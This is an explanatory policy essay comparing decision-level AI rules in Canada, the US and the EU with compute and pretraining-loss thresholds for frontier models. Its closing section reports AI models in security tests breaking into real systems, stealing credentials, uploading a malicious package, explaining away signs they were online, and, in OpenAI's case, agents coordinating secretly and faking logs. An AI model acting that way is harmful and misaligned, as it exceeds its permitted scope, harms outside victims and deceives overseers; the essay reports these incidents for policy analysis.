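The score also measures much more than consequences. The areas for the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together. Most of the other points depend on the technology, the data and how the department runs the project, though some depend on who the project serves. A system with all 60 points and none elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II. The directive would require a human decision only if the system scored about 27 more points, perhaps for using sensitive personal data or an algorithm that nobody can explain. The impact area was worth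 a third of the points in an earlier version of the questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat scored out of 126, and is now worth slightly less.

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has not studied how long a refusal affects people could therefore get a lower total than one that has studied it and found lasting harm. Outside reviewers may notice the problem at higher levels, where the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert to check the answers for Levels II and III and at least two for Level IV. It requires no review at Level I, where a system with a mistakenly low score would be placed.

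Many systems have modest scores. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload gives a raw score of 30, which put the tool in Level I under the version in use at the time.

Higher levels also require approval from more senior people. A department's top official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision of the directive, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the upper two levels. It also added that people reviewing a system's recommendations should check that the recommendations are accurate and appropriate.

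### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget chose an approach between a list and a score. In memo M-25-21 of April 2025, it told federal agencies to treat a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to education, housing, credit, employment or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The "principal basis" requirement is the memo's test of how much the AI influences the decision.

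The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as safety functions in dams and power grids or the diagnosis of patients. An agency can rebut the presumption by showing that its use does not meet the definition. The AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP similarly, but under the memo the agency's own chief AI officer makes the determination. Because the list is not exhaustive, agencies can also classify a use that nobody thought of in 2025 as high-impact.

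The same minimum practices apply to every high-impact use. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. They must also consult users and the public. The memo gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices, and requires them to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

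An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilot projects can also be exempt if they meet certain conditions.

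Some flexibility is sensible, because people could be hurt if an emergency service had to switch off a useful warning system over an unfinished test. But a faulty system can also do the most damage in critical operations, so the exception is likely to apply to some of the highest-stakes uses. A waiver also leaves the decision to an official of the agency that wants to use the system. Canada requires outside review and more senior approval as the stakes rise, while M-25-21 relies on the agency's own judgement and on later disclosure.

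### Notice, appeal and oversight

The lightest duty is to tell people that a system is involved. In Colorado, a deployer must do this before it uses the system to influence a consequential decision. A prominent public notice is enough, so the bank could put a link beside its online application form. California requires more detail, including what kinds of personal information affect the output and what part a human plays. A notice helps people who can go elsewhere, but it does much less for an applicant if every local bank uses similar software.

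Colorado's other duties begin after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal. Within 30 days, the bank must explain the decision in plain language, describe the program's role and tell the applicant what rights they have. The applicant can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data. If the program listed an old debt that the applicant had repaid, for example, the bank would have to provide a way to fix the record. But the applicant has no right to have a prediction or score corrected, so they could not demand a higher score just because they thought 540 was too low.

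The applicant can also request a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision. The bank must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the act does not define. It could naturally be read to let the bank refuse a review that would cost too much relative to the value of the transaction. That would give the least protection to people seeking small loans, even though a few hundred dollars can matter a great deal to someone who cannot pay the rent. The attorney general must write rules on this part of the act by 1 January 2027 and could narrow the phrase's meaning.

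Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. People cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under existing discrimination law. Until 2030, if the office thinks a company can correct a violation, it must normally give the company 60 days to do so before taking action. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. Because the department has so little staff to enforce a law covering seven fields, most people will depend on companies complying voluntarily.

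California gives people more control before the decision is made. A business must generally let them opt out of the automated process and have their case handled another way, or else let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan describes one exception, for tools that only assess a person's ability to perform in a job or on a course, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An opt-out protects even people who would never learn that the program had made a mistake, while an appeal only helps those who notice a bad result and have time to challenge it.

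Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint suitable people for this role. Neither article generally requires them to approve each decision. These two articles would let the bank's program refuse applicants automatically, as long as a competent employee was monitoring it and could step in.

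The supervisor's usefulness would depend on how much they could check. If the program handled 2,000 applications a day, a supervisor spending three minutes on each would need 100 hours to read them all. They would have to check a sample, or the cases the program flagged, and could easily miss a mistake that occurred occasionally in the rest. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that European law does too little to address the quality of human oversight or to integrate overseers into how organisations are run.

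### The default right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has a stricter rule for fully automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators treat this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not object. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, repeats the regulators' definition of solely automated decision-making, which is making decisions by technological means without human involvement.

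In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, uses an example from its British counterpart. A factory monitors a worker's productivity and automatically sets the pay for each shift from the results. Nobody reviews the figures before the system sets the pay, so the decision is solely automated. Article 22 would not apply if a manager considered the figures alongside other information before deciding the pay, as long as the manager's involvement was real.

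Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. PANELFIT, a European research project on data protection and ethics, quotes regulators' advice that an organisation without any of these grounds should not make solely automated decisions that have a high impact on people. It could instead give humans a much larger role.

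This means the bank already needs a legal basis to refuse loans automatically, long before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. Article 22 has no list of fields, so it can also cover decisions outside Annex III, such as a landlord's software rejecting tenants without human involvement, if losing the flat affects the applicant significantly enough. This breadth makes its scope less certain. A company can look up whether credit scoring is in Annex III, but it may need a lawyer, and eventually a court, to decide whether an effect is "similarly significant".

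### Decisions reserved to humans

The strongest duty short of a ban is to require that a human make the decision. Canada does this at its upper two impact levels. The AI Act does something similar for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Article 14 generally forbids a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Requiring a human decision is slower and costs more than allowing an appeal, but an appeal does little good if the harm is complete before anyone can bring one.

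The use of nuclear weapons is the extreme case, because the possible harm is as severe, widespread and irreversible as any human decision can cause. The AI Act expressly excludes military systems, and the state laws don't deal with nuclear weapons either. Governments have instead made political commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year.

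Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. The US and Chinese governments each recorded this in a separate written statement. The leaders did not sign a treaty, define human control or agree on a way to check compliance.

Their statement was also narrower than the American policy of 2022, because it covered the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose a warning system reports that missiles are ten minutes away and recommends an immediate response. If the president gives the order, a human has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but the president may not have had time to check whether the report was true. The American policy also covers actions critical to informing the president, so it would require human involvement at that stage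 too.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase is far broader than the 2024 statement, but it does not specify any decision that a human must make.

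## How well training compute tracks capability and harm

Decision-level rules are based directly on what is at stake, while a compute threshold relies on the assumptions that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model can do more harm. The first assumption is fairly easy to check with test scores. The second is harder to check because harm also depends on who uses a model and for what.

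### The case for compute in 2024

In their 2024 defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler relied on scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers use more compute. Models with fewer prediction errors had usually also performed better on useful tasks. They argued that more capable models bring more risk because people can misuse them for more things, and because people use them more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage.

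Their other arguments for a compute threshold were practical. A developer can estimate compute before training. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. And a company that cut its compute to avoid the rules would normally end up with a weaker, less risky model.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published a month after Newsom's veto, argued that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to require expensive safety tests of every new model, which could ruin many start-ups. The article proposed testing all models above a threshold and restricting only those with worrying results.

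Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm". They argued that regulators should use it as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and then base safeguards on the results. A fairly loose correlation is good enough for a filter, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because it might go unexamined.

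In the same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that training compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the difficulties she identified were real, but that she had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for and had misdescribed the existing rules. They accepted that better training methods would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually.

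Both positions date from a time when the leading language models were consistently the ones with the most training compute, as Transformer observed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run, because scaling laws described only that stage and later training usually added little to the total. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements after the first run could have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. Those later improvements became much more important over the next two years.

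### Capable models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The figure includes training after the first large run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the the disclosure covered only "most" models.

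Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 if any of its models has exceeded the compute threshold, but the law's definition of a frontier model leaves out some of the best models in the world. If compute thresholds are meant as a first filter, missing highly capable models is the most serious kind of error.

Older models show the same weakness. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Grok 3, the first model to cross 10²⁶, scores 139. So does R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

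6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By this formula, R1's training compute is less than a thirtieth of Grok 3's and below both the EU and American thresholds. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the formula leaves out R1's later training, and R1 works through problems at length before it answers, which raises its score. But a regulator that looked only at compute would have thought the two models were very different.

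Compute still matters. McCandlish describes it as an important foundation for AI research, and a developer with a good method can usually get more out of that method by adding chips. But the correlation between compute and capability is weaker across different companies or models from different years, and a fixed legal threshold applies the same cutoff to all of them.

### Pretraining loss

If compute misses improvements in method, regulators could measure something closer to ability. One candidate is pretraining loss. Developers usually train a large model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving problems, and the training rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

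L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 41%, its loss would be about 0.9, and at 50% it would be about 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) disclosed the losses of OpenAI's own models and proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress. He expects major new abilities to appear at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He therefore proposes that companies agree on "common limits", using loss and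 other measurements, and stay within them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to the present method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods. If a company found a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit would still apply at the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also stayed useful as a measure while many tests of ability became obsolete.

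Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming that larger pretraining runs would remain the route to better AI, just as evidence suggested that this route might be "hitting a wall". That describes OpenAI's progress in 2025 fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress must have come from training done after pretraining. But progress in pretraining then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

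The size of this acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the company admits the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Why a limit on loss could fail

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

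The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's own scores are very close:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score, Anthropic's version | Score, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
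| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Their capability scores don't overlap even within Epoch AI's margins of error, with GPT-4.5's range ending at 139 and o3's starting at 144. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the minimum it can probably do, but not the maximum.

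These figures weaken the case for loss as a measure of capability more than the case for compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the AI Act includes it in its total. A threshold on total compute would therefore count at least some of the extra training behind o1 and o3, but a regulator still couldn't use it to determine how much each extra operation had improved the models' abilities.

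Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the number. A change in training might make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, so a company could stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing one would be infinite. That trick would be obvious, but auditors might need to read the company's training code and data to detect subtler ones.

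Even honest companies can report numbers that don't compare. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700:

1,170 ÷ 1,300 = 0.90

1,170 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.69

The second model would appear to be within Pachocki's danger zone and the first well short of it. A simple solution is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, also think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common test text.

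The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could thus make models behave worse without making them less capable.

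The AI Futures Project adds that companies would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the agreement, progress could jump. The group also thinks existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. It still concludes that Pachocki's proposal "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals", because a delay is worth having even if companies later catch up.

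The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, mainly about whether loss is useful enough to start with. Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track loss together with a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Efficiency and the falling cost of a capability

When developers find better designs, data or training methods, they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If C is the compute a capability needs today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs:

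C ÷ gᵗ

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated an improvement of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take this much in two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The compute needed to train a model with that capability would start above both the American and European thresholds and end up below both. It would drop below 10²⁵ after about 15 months. If the capability was dangerous when the first company reached it, it would be just as dangerous when a company with a thirty-sixth of the compute reached it, unless defences had improved.

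The rate is very uncertain, however. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the same capability would still take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, and would fall below the EU threshold after about three and a half years.

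The slower rate is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and studied only pretraining with public methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help much more in large runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Estimates from test scores are probably too high if companies train their models to do well on the tests. A lawmaker setting a threshold for the next five years therefore has to allow for a wide range of rates.

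Companies keep building larger models, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are behind the frontier, while models below it gain capabilities that were once found only at the frontier. The first problem is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, so Heim and Koessler did not think it obvious which way it should move.

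In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would cross the thresholds. They projected the total compute developers would use for training, then divided it among larger and smaller models according to past patterns. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence. A threshold kept at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year.

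These forecasts are hard to check because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that counts of models above 10²⁶ may be too high when they rely on outside estimates, at least for one major developer. It matters less for the 10²⁵ forecast, since a model can be well below the American threshold and still exceed the European one.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

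Anthropic supported SB 53 and its training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though McCandlish says the company saw that number as a starting point. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models. The proposal drew more attention in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Mowshowitz lists Amodei's principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees.

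David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, so the rules would also cover much less capable systems. He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that rich companies can easily absorb. Axios reported that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

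McCandlish defended the lower threshold four days later, though not in direct reply to Sacks. He argued that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because of it. He also said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do, so more Claude models would be covered.

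That is a fair reply to the charge of self-interest, although a company covered by a rule can still gain from it if its rivals find compliance harder. The reply also weakens Sacks's comparison, because if most of this year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, then many strong models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, even if the largest used a hundred times the threshold.

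The effect on small firms depends on the cost of training and the wording of the law. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours at the speed the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run alone would cost roughly $11 million. Very few independent developers could afford this, but a well-funded start-up could. Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, so a start-up might be exempt anyway, depending on how the law defined "large".

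The EU already uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which any company that sells a model there has to take into account. If a federal law copied that number but, like the state laws, left out the EU's procedure for seeking an exemption, a developer whose model crossed the threshold but was mediocre could not get it exempted. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against that law than against one that let officials exempt models after a cheap initial test.

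### From capability to harm

Even if regulators could measure a model's capability perfectly, they could not infer its harm from that measurement, because two copies of the same model can have very different effects.

The harm a model does depends heavily on who has access to it. A company may keep a model for its own staff, sell access over the internet or publish it for download. If a customer of an online service starts planning an attack, the company can close the account, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

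The harm a model can do also depends on its tools. A model that only writes text needs a person to act on its advice. If a bank connects the same model to its payment system, a mistake can move money before anyone reads the output. The bank can do this after training, so the possible damage grows with no change in training compute.

Safeguards can reduce the harm a capable model causes. A filter that blocks dangerous biological questions, for example, can make the model much less useful to a novice, as long as nobody obtains an unfiltered copy. A regulator therefore needs to know how well the filter works and how well the company protects the model from theft.

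The number of users can change the total harm by orders of magnitude. Say a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in a million conversations. A clinic that has 200 conversations a day with it would get one such answer about every 14 years. An app with 50 million conversations a day would produce 50 daily. Heim and Koessler suggested combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, although nobody knows those numbers before release. User numbers are also a poor guide to the harm from deliberate attacks, since a single user might injure thousands of people.

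Heim and Koessler mention two conditions outside the model: how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, and how well society can cope. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is a serious threat to a hospital that takes a year to install repairs, but much less of a threat to one that installs them within a day and could use the same model to find the flaws before an attacker does. A capability may therefore become less dangerous over time, even as it becomes cheaper to obtain.

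Some harms require a capable model. A model that knows too little biology cannot help anyone make a weapon, however many people use it, so it makes sense to look for that danger among the most capable models. But a small program that decides a bank's loans can cause a family to lose its house, because the bank has given it the power to refuse them.

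## The same cases under both thresholds

Six cases show what the two kinds of threshold cover. Three are real: a health care program that favoured white patients, break-ins by Claude models during security tests, and attacks that used cheap open models. The other three are ordinary uses of a frontier model (here, one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP). The table applies the EU, Colorado, California, New York and Illinois laws as if all were already in force.

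| Case | Compute threshold | Decision list | Scale of consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small statistical model allocating extra health care | No | In the EU, if a public health service uses it; mostly not in Colorado or California | Actual: less help for sick Black patients, in a program affecting millions |
| Frontier model writing advertising | Yes, for the developer | No | Low |
| Frontier model ranking job applicants | Yes, for the developer | Yes, for the employer | Serious for each person, and large if many employers use it |
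| Claude models breaking into real systems during tests | Yes for the company, but it had no clear duty to report the break-ins | No | Actual: stolen credentials and data; possible: far worse |
| Frontier model used only for its developer's research | Yes in the American states, doubtful in the EU | No | Unknown, possibly extreme |
| Cheap open model used by attackers | Only if the model is large enough | No | Actual: downtime and intrusions at many organisations |

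A "yes" means only that somebody has duties, which may have little to do with the harm.

### Health care, advertising and hiring

Many American health systems use commercial programs to pick out patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one program that affected millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted what a patient's care would cost instead of how ill the patient was, and because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

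Like the bank's loan program, a simple statistical model of this kind is far too small for any compute threshold to cover.

Colorado and California both include health care in their lists of covered decisions, but Colorado exempts most hospitals from its main duties, and California's rules leave out non-profits, which run many American hospitals. In the EU, Annex III would cover a similar program if a public health service used it to decide who is eligible for care. The health service would then have to appoint a competent overseer, and the company that made the program would have to check its data for bias.

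Of those two duties, the check for bias addresses the harm much more directly. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing groups of patients. An overseer who looked at one patient's score might have seen an accurate prediction of cost. A right to appeal would not have helped much either, because Black patients could not tell from their own scores that the program gave healthier white patients the same priority.

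When an advertising agency uses a frontier model to write slogans, only the model's developer has duties. It must produce a report on the model and, if it is a large company, a safety framework. Neither document covers misleading slogans. If the agency also used software to choose who sees a job advertisement, that software could be high-risk under the decision-level rules, because Annex III lists the targeting of job advertisements.

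An employer that uses the same model to rank job applicants is covered in all three places if it is large enough to come under California's rules. It has much the same duties as the bank: explanation and human review in Colorado, usually an opt-out or appeal in California, and human oversight in the EU. If the employer turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the AI Act can treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, a role with heavier duties.

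Meanwhile, the developer has the same duties as in the slogan case. If the model ranks women below equally qualified men, these duties do little to help the women, because a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without ever testing how its model ranks CVs. Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation points out that frontier laws are not designed to protect civil rights and that other laws are, including Colorado's act and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act.

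### California's test for catastrophic risk

SB 53 does include a measure of consequences, although it applies only to companies above the compute threshold. In the text archived by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

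- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Training compute determines which companies the law covers, and those companies have to assess the dangers that meet this definition. The risk can arise while a company develops, stores or uses a model, even if the model is never released. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

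The definition covers two parts of the scale of consequence, severity and the number of people affected, but not whether the harm can be undone. An accident that kills 20 people and destroys little property is below the threshold, while one that does $1.1 billion of damage is above it, even if insurers pay for all the repairs within a year.

The single-incident requirement leaves out even more. Suppose a health care program running on a frontier model shortened thousands of lives by sending help to the wrong patients. The deaths would be spread over many hospitals and several years, and the model would have done none of the three things on the list. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, even though far more than 50 people would have died.

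A high bar is defensible in a law about disasters because a developer can't study every possible harm in equal depth. The events of 2026 showed that it causes more trouble when the same definition also helps decide which incidents a company must report.

### The break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The developer usually switches off the filters that would block hacking in the public version, to measure what the underlying model can do. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

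On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and still connected to the internet.

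In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

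In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic could reach two of the victims of the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

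Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In a later, harsher assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their task despite the possible harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Rules that list consequential decisions, such as choosing a tenant or an employee, don't cover these break-ins, because no one was using Claude to make such a decision. The break-ins would still have happened even if Anthropic had complied with every one of those rules.

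The model-level laws are more relevant, since Anthropic develops frontier models. But SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents only for models above the 10²⁶ threshold. If a model involved in a break-in was below the threshold, the law only encourages the company to report the incident.

Even above the threshold, the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. These are death or injury after someone gains access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only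 if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Claude break-ins do not seem to fit any of these. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no concealment. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins.

OpenAI's case came closer to the reporting threshold. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of its agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate secretly, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deception. But on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The outside investigation that described the agents' behaviour appeared later that month.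 It makes the deception easier to establish, but a regulator would still have to show an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to meet.

Lowering the 10²⁶ threshold, as Anthropic proposes, would not change this by itself, because the definition of an incident would still exclude most break-ins that hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that reports are meant to help officials find out how dangerous an event was, so it makes little sense to require proof of the danger first.

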